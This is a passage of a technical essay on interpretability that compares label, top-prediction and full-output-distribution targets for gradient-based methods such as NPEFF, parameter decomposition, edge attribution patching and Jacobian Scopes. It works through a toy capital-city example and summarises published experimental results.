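Matena and Raffel developed their method as an alternative to grouping examples by their loss gradients. Grouping relies on the idea that if the network uses the same mechanism for two examples, their gradients will fall on the same weights. But each example goes in exactly one group, so grouping works only if each prediction comes from a single mechanism. They expect most predictions to come from several. In the capital-city example, one mechanism might favour famous cities and another might favour capitals, and the probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would reflect both.

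### One Fisher matrix per example

The Fisher matrix can represent several influences at once. At the logits, one can write it as a sum over pairs of outputs:

diag(p) − ppᵀ = Σ_{i<j} pᵢpⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ

For the capital-city sentence, the Sydney-Canberra contrast has a weight of 0.14, the Sydney-Melbourne contrast 0.07, and the Canberra-Melbourne contrast 0.02. The matrix therefore contains every contrast an analyst might choose, each weighted by the probabilities of its two outputs.

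The gradient for a single output merges these contrasts into one direction, so it can miss some mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism raises Canberra's logit by 1 and lowers Melbourne's by 2. To first order, these changes shift Sydney's log-probability by −0.2 and +0.2, which cancel. The gradient for Sydney, the top prediction, therefore misses the mechanism, even though its Fisher value is 0.6. The gradient for the label, Canberra, detects this mechanism but misses another, with a Fisher value of 5.6, that raises Sydney's logit by 1 and lowers Melbourne's by 7.

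NPEFF approximates the Fisher matrix of each example x as

F(x) ≈ Σ_j w_j(x) h_j h_jᵀ, with every w_j(x) ≥ 0

Each h_j is a direction in weight space that all examples share, and w_j(x) measures how much example x depends on it. An example can depend on several directions at once, which clustering doesn't allow. The algorithm alternates between updating the w's and the h's to reduce the squared error over all examples. Matena and Raffel scale every F(x) to the same size before fitting, because a few atypical examples with very large matrices would otherwise dominate.

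Researchers interpret a part by reading the examples with the highest w for it. In a model that sorted questions by topic, one part responded most to questions about losing weight quickly. Human raters found a common theme in 78 per cent of the parts they saw for this task and 90 per cent for trivia questions. They found one in 3 and 1 per cent of random groups of examples, respectively.

### The whole distribution against the top prediction

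The main experiments used SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, on four tasks. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative, questions by topic (10 classes) and user requests by intent (151 classes). It also answered trivia questions, where its answer could be any token in its vocabulary.

Matena and Raffel call a part tuned to a prediction if the model made the same prediction on all 16 of its top examples. It is tuned to a label if all 16 have the same correct answer. They were most interested in parts tuned to a label but not to a prediction. Such a part responds to something relevant in the text even when other influences lead the model to a different answer. The table gives the percentage of parts of each kind:

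| Method | Prediction, 2 classes | Prediction, 10 | Prediction, 151 | Label only, 2 classes | Label only, 10 | Label only, 151 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 69.1 | 35.7 | 22.9 | 15.0 | 1.9 | 20.5 |
| Same factorization, top-prediction gradients | 69.5 | 94.7 | 87.1 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Clustering, top-prediction gradients | 100 | 99.9 | 96.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two classes, the first two rows should agree, because the choice of output changes only the size of each example's matrix, and scaling removes that difference. Real labels would also have given the same matrices. With more classes, the top-prediction version mostly finds parts that are associated with one answer, while NPEFF also finds influences on the other answers.

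This is good evidence that one gradient leaves out much of what affects a prediction, but it isn't a comparison with real labels. Matena and Raffel used the top prediction in both alternatives so that neither would need labels. Using their measure to evaluate real labels wouldn't be fair, since factorizing label gradients would probably produce many parts tuned to labels simply because the labels went into the calculation.

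Sampling outputs was a weaker substitute for the model's full output distribution than the random mixtures of log-probabilities that NPEFF normally uses. With 151 classes, sampling reduced the share of label-only parts from 20.5 to 11.3 per cent. Matena and Raffel explain that a few samples can easily miss the correct answer when the model gives it a low probability.

Matena and Raffel also tested whether the model uses these parts, by moving its weights along each h_j and measuring the KL divergence from the original predictions. On the trivia task, moving the weights along an NPEFF direction changed the predictions on that part's top examples 45 times as much as on random examples. The ratio was 33 for gradient clusters and 51 for the top-prediction version of the factorization. The top-prediction version also did slightly better than NPEFF on the other three tasks. Matena and Raffel suggest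 that it finds the influences that dominate the top answer, so disturbing them changes the predictions more. The whole distribution therefore reveals more influences, but the top prediction may be enough if the goal is only to disrupt the model's main answer.

### Splitting the weights into components

NPEFF finds directions that matter, but they don't add up to the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which is meant to decompose the network fully. APD writes the weights as a sum of components P₁, P₂ and so on. It searches for components that are individually simple, with only a few needed for any one input.

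For each input, APD scores every component, keeps those with the highest scores and runs the network with only these. Training then adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the same output as the original. The score is

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o (∇f_o(x) · P_c)² )

where f_o is the network's o-th output, d is the number of outputs, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. The product inside the brackets, which we can call v_o, estimates how much component c contributes to output o. No label appears in the formula, and every output counts equally.

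Counting all outputs equally is a poor choice for a language model. A component that raises the logits of all three cities by 1 scores 1, although it doesn't affect the probabilities. A component that raises only Melbourne's logit by 1 gets a score of 0.58, the same as one that raises only Sydney's. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the score would mostly reflect tokens the model almost never produces.

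Weighting the logits by diag(p) − ppᵀ would fix this. The squared score would become

P_cᵀ F(x) P_c = Σ_o p_o v_o² − (Σ_o p_o v_o)²

which is the Fisher matrix's estimate of how far the predictions depend on the component. Half of it approximates the KL divergence that removing the component would cause. The component that raises all three logits now scores zero, while the squared scores for Sydney and Melbourne are 0.21 and 0.09.

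Braun and colleagues tested APD only on small artificial networks that predict numbers and are trained with squared error. With that loss, the Fisher matrix for one input is JᵀJ, so APD's squared score is already the Fisher version divided by d. The experiments therefore couldn't distinguish between the two weightings, but they showed that a label-free score can lead to the right components. In a network that stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the true ones but were about 6 per cent too short. In a network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function, but some components also contained part of a second function.

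### Why ablation replaced the gradient

Braun and colleagues already doubted their gradient scores, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and removing a component can be a large one. Suppose a model is answering a yes-or-no question, and one component raises the logit for "yes" from 0 to 10. The model then answers "yes" with a probability of 0.99995. The gradient predicts that removing the component would lower this probability by about 0.0005, but it would fall to 0.5.

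The Fisher version has the same fault. It predicts a KL divergence of 0.0023, while the true value is 0.69, about 300 times as large. Using the model's whole output distribution removes the need to choose a target, but it doesn't make a local estimate accurate for a large change.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped gradient scores for this reason. They note that such scores are often poor estimates of causal importance and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, which are matrices of rank one and take much less memory than APD's components. A small trained network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for the current input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

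m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, and one with g = 0 can lose any fraction of its strength. Training penalises high values of g, and also penalises any difference between the outputs of the altered network and the original. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest measuring that difference with the KL divergence. The target is therefore still the model's own output distribution, but SPD compares two complete runs of the network instead of extrapolating from one.

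Random ablation can miss subcomponents that cancel each other out. If one raises Sydney's logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversarial search for the combination of ablations that changes the output most. They applied the resulting method, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 active at each token.

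This work uses labels only to check the result. The original model's average cross-entropy loss on real text was 2.71, and randomly ablating the supposedly unimportant subcomponents raised it to 2.84. But an adversarial search of 20 steps found ablations with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, and a search of 160 steps found ablations with a divergence of 25.3. Some of these subcomponents can clearly matter in combination, although the paper argues that a good decomposition needn't withstand every possible attack.

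### Grouping subcomponents by Fisher similarity

A mechanism may involve several subcomponents in different layers, but SPD and VPD don't group subcomponents into mechanisms. They could be grouped by whether they have similar effects on the output (Fisher similarity) or by whether they are important on the same inputs (coactivation). Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an experiment comparing the two, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. In it, Mayner named Fisher similarity as the primary method in advance and predicted that it would perform better.

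Mayner took 20 published decompositions of small networks, 15 from SPD and five from VPD, and changed only the measure of similarity used for grouping. The adjusted Rand index compares the resulting groups with the known mechanisms. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The last column of the table shows how well each measure separates pairs from the same mechanism from other pairs, with 0.5 meaning no information:

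| Similarity measure | Adjusted Rand index | Separation of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Shuffled control | −0.001 | 0.501 |
| Fisher cosine similarity | −0.012 | 0.422 |

The prediction failed in all four families of networks. The gap between coactivation and Fisher similarity was 1.004 (95% confidence interval 0.985 to 1.016). K-FAC did better than the Fisher measure, mainly because it scored 0.8 on the VPD networks. So gradients can carry some information about which subcomponents belong together.

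Similar effects don't imply a shared mechanism. For example, two subcomponents might both make "Sydney" more likely, but one is active after questions about opera houses and the other after questions about the 2000 Olympics. In cases like this that Mayner constructed, with identical effects and independent triggers, coactivation beat Fisher similarity by 0.484. Such cases can't fully explain the published results if each function has its own output, as in the networks that Braun and colleagues built.

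Fisher similarity did better than coactivation (0.36 versus about zero) on 27 artificial decompositions in which coactivation carried no useful information. Mayner treats this as a diagnostic result for one way of building test cases, and doesn't claim that Fisher similarity works whenever coactivation fails.

A follow-up tested the groupings on the 67-million-weight language model, whose true mechanisms are unknown. Mayner kept only some of the groups active and measured the KL divergence from the intact model, averaging over different numbers of groups. Coactivation gave the lowest divergence. The divergence was 0.0113 higher with Fisher similarity and 0.0109 higher with K-FAC, but only 0.0070 higher with a control that ignored the direction of each effect.

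The contrast was larger on the prompts used to test specific behaviours. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups chosen by coactivation lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, while removing those chosen by K-FAC lowered it by only 1.8. But removing the coactivation groups also disrupted unrelated text more, so part of the contrast may reflect a larger intervention.

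The language-model test also favours coactivation because VPD learned its importance values by minimising the KL divergence under ablation, and Mayner's main measure is also a KL divergence under ablation. In addition, the text had no document identifiers, so passages from one document could appear in both the validation and test data. The near-perfect result on the small networks is stronger evidence for coactivation. None of this favours real labels, since coactivation doesn't use them. The results show that a matrix can correctly describe the sensitivity of the model's outputs and still poorly identify which parts work together.

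### Three objectives for finding a circuit

In its post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD team says that adversarial ablation mattered for finding the parts behind particular outputs, and that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods. Most of those methods look for circuits, which are small sets of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them that together carry out a task. Unlike the decomposition methods, circuit discovery usually starts with a behaviour the analyst has chosen.

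The standard tool is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted one, such as "The key on the cabinet". The researcher then reruns the clean prompt with one connection's activation copied from the corrupted run, to see how the output changes. GPT-2 small, a popular model for this research, has 32,491 connections, so testing each one separately is slow.

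Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores a connection as

(e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e

where e is the activation and L is the objective, with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. L can be the log-probability of the label, the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, or the KL divergence from the unmodified model.

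The capital-city example shows how much the choice matters. Each row of this table describes a patch that lowers the logits of the cities named by 1. The label is Canberra, and the logit difference is Canberra minus Sydney:

| Logits lowered | Label log-probability, gradient | Logit difference, gradient | KL, gradient | KL, Fisher estimate | KL, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | +0.7 | +1 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.116 |
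| Melbourne | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Sydney and Canberra | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label's log-probability falls if Melbourne's logit rises, which doesn't affect the logit difference. The KL divergence reflects any change in the probabilities, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether a component helps or harms the right answer.

The gradient of the label's log-probability also shrinks as the model becomes confident. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this objective and warns that first-order scores are unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero. The logit difference avoids this problem at the final softmax because its gradients with respect to the two logits are always +1 and −1. Its gradient can still shrink earlier in the model, for instance where an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one word.

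### Why the KL gradient is zero

With the KL divergence, a zero gradient on the clean prompt is unavoidable, because the divergence is at its minimum when the patched and unpatched predictions are the same. In terms of the logits, if p is the clean prediction and q the modified one, the gradient of the divergence is

q − p

This is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with the model's own clean probabilities in place of the label. It is zero until q moves away from p.

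Running the patch itself avoids the problem, because it compares two different predictions and needs no gradient. ACDC, an earlier method that removes connections one at a time, works this way, and its developers recommended the KL divergence because it applies to any task. Another option is to keep the second-order term, which is the Fisher estimate in the table. It is nonzero on the clean run and fairly accurate for these patches, but it too can be badly wrong for large changes.

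Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the gradient along a path instead. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the input embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts, z′ and z, in several proportions. The score of a connection from component u to component v is

(e′_u − e_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂e_v

where e_u and e′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, e_v is the input to v, and m is the number of steps. They use five steps.

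Applying the same idea directly to the logits shows how this helps. Suppose a patch lowers Sydney's logit by 1 and the path restores it in five equal steps. The gradients q − p for Sydney after each step are −0.188, −0.138, −0.090, −0.044 and 0. Their average, multiplied by the change of −1, gives an estimate of 0.092. The actual KL divergence is 0.116, and the plain gradient estimate is zero. The path estimate is a little low because the formula includes the clean end of the path, where the gradient vanishes, but not the corrupted end, where it is largest. More steps would bring it closer to 0.116.

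### Do the circuits reproduce the behaviour?

Syed and colleagues compared their circuits with ones that researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. EAP with task-specific objectives, such as the logit difference, matched the hand-found circuits best on two tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence did so on the third. EAP's success didn't come from accurate estimates, since its scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the effects of actual patching on a task about completing Python documentation. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by hand can be wrong or incomplete.

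Hanna and colleagues used a stricter test, which they call faithfulness. They replaced every activation outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance on the task remained. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG matched or outperformed EAP. The gap was large on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections.

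EAP-IG with the KL divergence did well even though the test measured logit or probability differences, which it wasn't designed to preserve. For each task, Hanna and colleagues picked the smallest circuit that kept at least 85 per cent of the model's performance, and all of these circuits came from either actual patching or EAP-IG with the KL divergence. On a task about naming categories, such as "gems" for diamonds, the KL version recovered the model's full performance with 2,000 connections, while EAP recovered about half.

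They advise caution about that last result because the circuits found with actual patching didn't perform as well. The KL version may have left out attention heads that work against the right answer. Such a circuit would get a high faithfulness score despite being an incomplete account of the model.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, cite evidence that corrupting prompts for the same task in different ways can lead to different circuits. They propose a method that finds circuits without corrupted prompts. It computes weight gradients for 100 examples of a task, averages each example's gradient over five paraphrases, and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions the examples share within each layer.

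They tested it against EAP and both versions of EAP-IG on 12 tasks, using GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, another small language model. Overall it did about as well as these methods or better. Among the ten highest-ranked attention heads, it beat all three on four of the six tasks the paper presents in detail. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than a random order. As in Matena and Raffel's experiments, the useful information lay in patterns across examples, which are lost when each component is reduced to a single number.

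The gradients still need a target. Zhang and colleagues use the difference in logits or probabilities between correct and incorrect answers, so an analyst who chose a different incorrect answer could get a different circuit.

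## Which output should an explanation of the input differentiate?

Input attribution scores the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image rather than the network's internal parts. A word has thousands of derivatives, one for each number in its embedding. One can combine them into a single score by taking either the length of the gradient or its dot product with the embedding, though only the dot product can be negative.

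### One prompt, five targets

Suppose the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits, has only three entries. The first raises Sydney's logit, the second raises Canberra's, and the third raises all three cities' logits equally. A hidden state of (1.95, 0.69, 0) then gives the usual probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Suppose also that each word of "The capital of Australia is" has a single adjustable strength. Strengthening "capital" raises the second entry at a rate of 1. Strengthening "Australia" raises the first entry at a rate of 1 and the third at a rate of 2. Strengthening "is" raises only the third, at a rate of 4. The scores depend on the target:

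| Target | "capital" | "Australia" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of Sydney | 0 | +3 | +4 |
| Logit of Canberra (the label) | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| Log-probability of Sydney | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Log-probability of Canberra | +0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Sydney's logit minus Canberra's | −1 | +1 | 0 |

With either logit as the target, "is" gets the highest score, although it has no effect on the probabilities. With either log-probability as the target, "is" scores zero, and the other scores show that "Australia" makes Sydney more likely while "capital" makes Canberra more likely. The label's loss gives the scores in the fourth row with the signs reversed.

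The log-probability is closely related to the contrast in the last row. If z_k is the logit of output k, then

∇ log p_c = Σ_{k≠c} p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k)

This is a sum of contrasts between output c and every rival, each weighted by the rival's probability. For "Australia" and Sydney it gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves the equivalent formula for probabilities, which has an extra factor of p_c. The proof is for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a late layer's activations and displays the result as a heatmap over the image. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the heatmap for the cat's logit also highlighted the dog. Using the cat's probability instead subtracted the dog's heatmap, which removed the highlighting on the dog.

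The disadvantage is that every weight p_k approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Cai shows an image that a network classified as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The animal was highlighted in the logit's heatmap but not in the probability's. Software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, so a small gradient is harmless by itself, but numbers this small can be lost to rounding.

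Cai therefore uses the sum of the logit and the log-probability as the target. In the capital-city example, this gives −0.2 for "capital", 3.3 for "Australia" and 4 for the irrelevant word "is", which again scores highest. Using the difference between two logits avoids both problems, but the analyst has to choose which other output to compare against.

Cai chooses the model's prediction over the label, arguing that using the true label makes a test of the explanation depend on the model's accuracy as well. When a network mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, the heatmap for "hammerhead" highlighted only the tail, which suggested a cause for the mistake.

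### A shift that leaves every prediction unchanged

The high score for "is" illustrates a general objection to logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits. That amount can be any function g of the input. Replacing every logit z_i(x) with z_i(x) + g(x) leaves every probability the same for every input, but it changes each logit's gradient to

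∇z_i(x) + ∇g(x)

Since g is arbitrary, the gradient of a single logit can highlight anything, depending on the choice of g. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, an image classifier, by adding the activity at the top-left corner of a late layer, multiplied by 10, to every logit. The logit heatmaps for a football, a maze and a dog then all highlighted the top-left corner. The predictions and the probability heatmaps stayed the same. The shift doesn't affect the loss, so further training wouldn't remove it.

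Such a shift doesn't change the log-probability, the probability, the label's loss or the difference between two logits, because g cancels. It does change a single logit and Cai's sum, which contains g once.

The objection proves that logit gradients can mislead, but ordinary networks may not contain a large shift of this kind. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves ask why logit gradients usually look sensible, and suggest that a logit also estimates, up to a constant, how common an image is within its class. Its gradient would then show what would make the image more typical of that class.

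To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained a network on CIFAR-100 with a penalty that improves the estimate, which lowered its accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. They then used its gradients to choose unimportant pixels for an ordinary network. Removing these pixels hurt the ordinary network less than removing those chosen using its own gradients. A logit gradient may therefore partly describe what a class looks like, instead of what the network uses to tell it from other classes. They advise against tools based on logit gradients.

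They don't consider gradients taken after the softmax reliable either. Adding a small, high-frequency wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change the derivative for each pixel by mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while a derivative can change by up to 10. They add that when a prediction is confident, the loss gradient is tiny, and noise left over from training can dominate it.

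These faults are in one respect less serious than the one caused by the shift, which changes a logit's gradient without changing the model's predictions. The wave does change how the model responds to tiny changes in the input, so the gradient is correct but uninformative about larger changes.

### Three directions in the final hidden state

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, treat the choice of target as a choice of direction. Let y be the final hidden state and x_t the embedding of the word at position t. The matrix J_t contains the rate at which each entry of y changes with each entry of x_t. For a direction v in the hidden state, the score of the word is

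‖vᵀJ_t‖

To first order, this is the furthest y can move along v per unit of change in the embedding. Computing the full matrix J_t would require a backward pass for every entry of y. But the score depends only on the gradient of the single number vᵀy, with v held fixed, so one backward pass gives the scores of all the words. Liu and colleagues propose three choices of v.

*Semantic Scope* sets v to the target token's row of the output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logits are z = Wy, so vᵀy is the target token's logit, and Semantic Scope is the length of an ordinary logit gradient.

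*Fisher Scope* follows the whole predictive distribution. A small change d in the hidden state changes the logits by Wd. The Fisher matrix at the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, so the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ dᵀFd, where

F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

Multiplying this out gives

F = Σ_k p_k (w_k − w̄)(w_k − w̄)ᵀ

where w_k is the output row of token k and w̄ is the average row, weighted by the model's probabilities. F is therefore the covariance matrix of the output rows. Fisher Scope sets v to its leading eigenvector u₁, the direction in which a small change alters the predictions most.

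For the capital-city prompt, u₁ is (0.77, −0.64, 0). Moving along it raises Sydney's logit and lowers Canberra's, so Fisher Scope approximately recovers the contrast between the two most likely cities without being given either. The third entry is zero because changing that coordinate shifts all the logits equally.

*Temperature Scope* tracks the model's confidence through the length of y. Lengthening y without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so doubling its length in the example would raise Sydney's probability from 0.7 to about 0.91. Temperature Scope sets v to y divided by its length, so that the score measures how much a word can change that length. Liu and colleagues show that when the possible answers are numbers and their probabilities form a bell curve, the variance of the curve is inversely proportional to the length of y. However, a change in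 the direction of y can also alter the model's confidence, and Temperature Scope does not measure this effect.

The example shows which of the three are immune to a common shift. Changing the third entry of y from 0 to 10 adds 10 to every logit and leaves the probabilities alone:

| Score | "capital" | "Australia" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope for Sydney | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Fisher Scope | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0 |
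| Temperature Scope, third entry 0 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Temperature Scope, third entry 10 | 0.07 | 2.15 | 3.92 |

Fisher Scope is unaffected by a shift that raises all the logits together. Such a shift does affect Semantic Scope, because it uses a single logit, and Temperature Scope, because the length of y includes the part that produces the shift.

### What the scopes found in language models

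Liu and colleagues illustrate the three scopes on LLaMA-3.2, a family of small open language models. Semantic Scope attributed the word "liberal", describing a person, mainly to "Columbia" in the prompt, and "conservative" to "the South". They read this as a sign of possible political bias. The difference between the logits for "liberal" and "conservative" would be a better target for that claim, because a word that raises both isn't evidence of which one the model favours.

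In a Fisher Scope analysis of a translation of Dante's *Inferno*, when the model translated "mondo" as "world", the influence came mostly from that one Italian word. For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the model spread its probability over several possible wordings, and the influence came from several words of the source. A single target token would have represented only one of these wordings.

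Temperature Scope suited sequences of two-digit numbers. When the model continued a series from the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of the weather, earlier stretches that resembled the latest values had the most influence. For a random walk, recent values mattered most. In one Lorenz series, the model gave some probability to about 20 numbers, and the correct one was 84. According to Liu and colleagues, using Semantic Scope with 84 as the target gave a misleading picture of the forecast. Fisher Scope gave low scores to early values, perhaps because it also counts tokens that aren't numbers.

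These cases are plausible, but nobody knows the true influences in them, so they can't show which target is best.

### The missing sign

Fisher Scope gives "Australia" 0.77 and "capital" 0.64 without showing that "Australia" favours Sydney and "capital" favours Canberra. Its scores are gradient lengths, so they are never negative, and neither are the scores from the other two scopes. For Semantic Scope, the dot product of the gradient with the embedding can recover a sign. That isn't enough for Fisher Scope, because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. For example, (0.77, −0.64, 0) and (−0.77, 0.64, 0) describe the same direction of greatest change.

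An analyst can fix the sign by deciding that positive means towards Sydney. The dot products are then +0.77 for "Australia" and −0.64 for "capital". But this still requires choosing an output, and with thousands of possible output tokens, one direction may raise some likely answers and lower others. Fisher Scope is therefore more useful for finding which words matter than for explaining why the model preferred one answer.

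It also omits part of the distribution's sensitivity. Liu and colleagues found that in LLaMA-3.2 1B, u₁ accounted on average for about 37 per cent of the total sensitivity in the hidden state, and the top ten directions for about 65 per cent. A word that acts mainly along the other directions gets a low score even if it changes the predictions considerably.

### Tests that remove the input

The usual test of an explanation is to remove the highest-scoring words or pixels and see how much the output changes. The tester has to choose which output to measure. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend probability or accuracy, because a change in the logit can come from a shift that adds the same amount to every logit, which softmax ignores.

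Liu and colleagues replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where the task is to predict a story's last word, and 1,000 German–English translations. Larger numbers in the table mean a larger fall, combined over the three percentages. Standard errors are 0.01 or 0.02:

| Method | LLaMA 3B, stories | LLaMA 3B, translation | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, translation | Gemma-3 4B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
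|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| Input × gradient | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 0.78 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 1.78 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 0.76 | 1.55 | 1.20 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 1.20 |

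Fisher Scope beat Semantic Scope in all six columns and in six more with smaller models, by 0.01 to 0.14. Temperature Scope was less consistent, ranging from 0.21 above Semantic Scope to 0.07 below it. How a method combines the derivatives affected the score almost as much as the choice of target. Input × gradient uses the same logit as Semantic Scope but multiplies each derivative by the embedding's value before taking the length, which changed the score by up to 0.11.

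Liu and colleagues find it surprising that Fisher Scope does so well, because it ignores the correct token and the test measures that token's log-probability. They conclude that influence on the whole distribution is a better guide to what causes a prediction than influence on one logit. Another possible explanation is that Fisher Scope removes changes common to all the logits, which can't affect the log-probability, while Semantic Scope's score includes them. The gradient of the correct token's log-probability would also remove these changes, but the comparison doesn't include it. If that gradient did as well as Fisher Scope, the advantage would come from removing the common changes, not from covering the other outputs.

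The missing sign also complicates the test. In the capital-city example, Fisher Scope ranks "Australia" first, but weakening that word makes the correct answer, Canberra, more likely. This would count against Fisher Scope in the test even though "Australia" has the larger effect on the predictions.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* recommends such path methods for probabilities, because the gradient is less likely to vanish along the whole path. In language models, however, Liu and colleagues found that gradients near the blank input were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, which hid the relevant words.

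Tests on image classifiers don't settle the choice between loss and logit gradients either. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, removed the pixels with the highest loss gradients and retrained the network. They expected most of their findings to hold for logit gradients too, since the loss gradient is a weighted sum of logit gradients. But the weights add to zero, so anything common to all the logits cancels out of the loss gradient but remains in each logit gradient.

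A test can also favour methods that differentiate the same output it measures. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) discusses a method that did better when it differentiated the probability instead of the logit. The reviewers considered this unsurprising because the test measured changes in probability.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to predict a particular class whenever an image contained a planted pattern, so a good explanation of that prediction should highlight the pattern. To test an explanation, they replaced its highest-scoring pixels with those of the original, clean image and checked whether the prediction changed. Using the clean pixels avoids the unnatural inputs created by blanking pixels.

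On this test, Grad-CAM and a similar method did better with probabilities, and path methods did better with logits. For plain gradient methods, neither output was consistently better, although the logit was better at locating the pattern. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew. The pattern changed the prediction in up to 100 per cent of images, so the models were probably close to certain, and probability gradients are weakest when a model is close to certain. The logit's advantage may not carry over to predictions as uncertain as the one about Australia's capital.

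## Do a model's output probabilities show what it believes?

An explanation built on the predictive distribution depends only on the model and the input. The weights and the prompt "The capital of Australia is" determine both the probabilities (0.7 for Sydney, 0.2 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne) and the Fisher matrix. An explanation built on the label also depends on the answer somebody wrote for that prompt, so it can bring in a fact the model lacks. The gradient for Canberra is still a fact about the model, but choosing Canberra instead of another city brings in outside information.

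Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove a version of this in *Don't be fooled* for explanations that keep only the highest-scoring parts of an input. If a method uses the true label to score the parts, those it keeps can predict the label better than the whole input does, because the method can leave out whatever counts against the label. Suppose "Australia" supplies all of Sydney's logit of 1.95. An explanation for Canberra would drop that word, and without it Canberra's probability would be 0.5. A reader who saw only the remaining words would think the model favoured Canberra.

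Explanations that don't use the label can't leak it in this way on average. But Jethani and colleagues prove that explaining only the top prediction can make that prediction look too likely, by hiding the evidence for the other classes. They prefer explanations that keep the whole distribution close to the one for the full input.

This is a good reason to use the predictive distribution when explaining what a model outputs, but it doesn't establish whether the output reveals what the model believes.

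### One claim in many wordings

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but a belief is about a claim, which many strings of tokens can express. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 and two other cities 0.2 and 0.1, and words each answer in two equally likely ways, such as "Sydney" and "It's Sydney". If we treat each of the six answers as one output, a weight that raises the logits of all the "It's" answers at a rate of one has a Fisher value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A weight that raises the logits of both Sydney answers at the same rate has a Fisher value of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The first weight looks more important, although it affects only the wording.

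One can correct this by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings before differentiating. If P(k) is the total probability of the answers z that mean k, then

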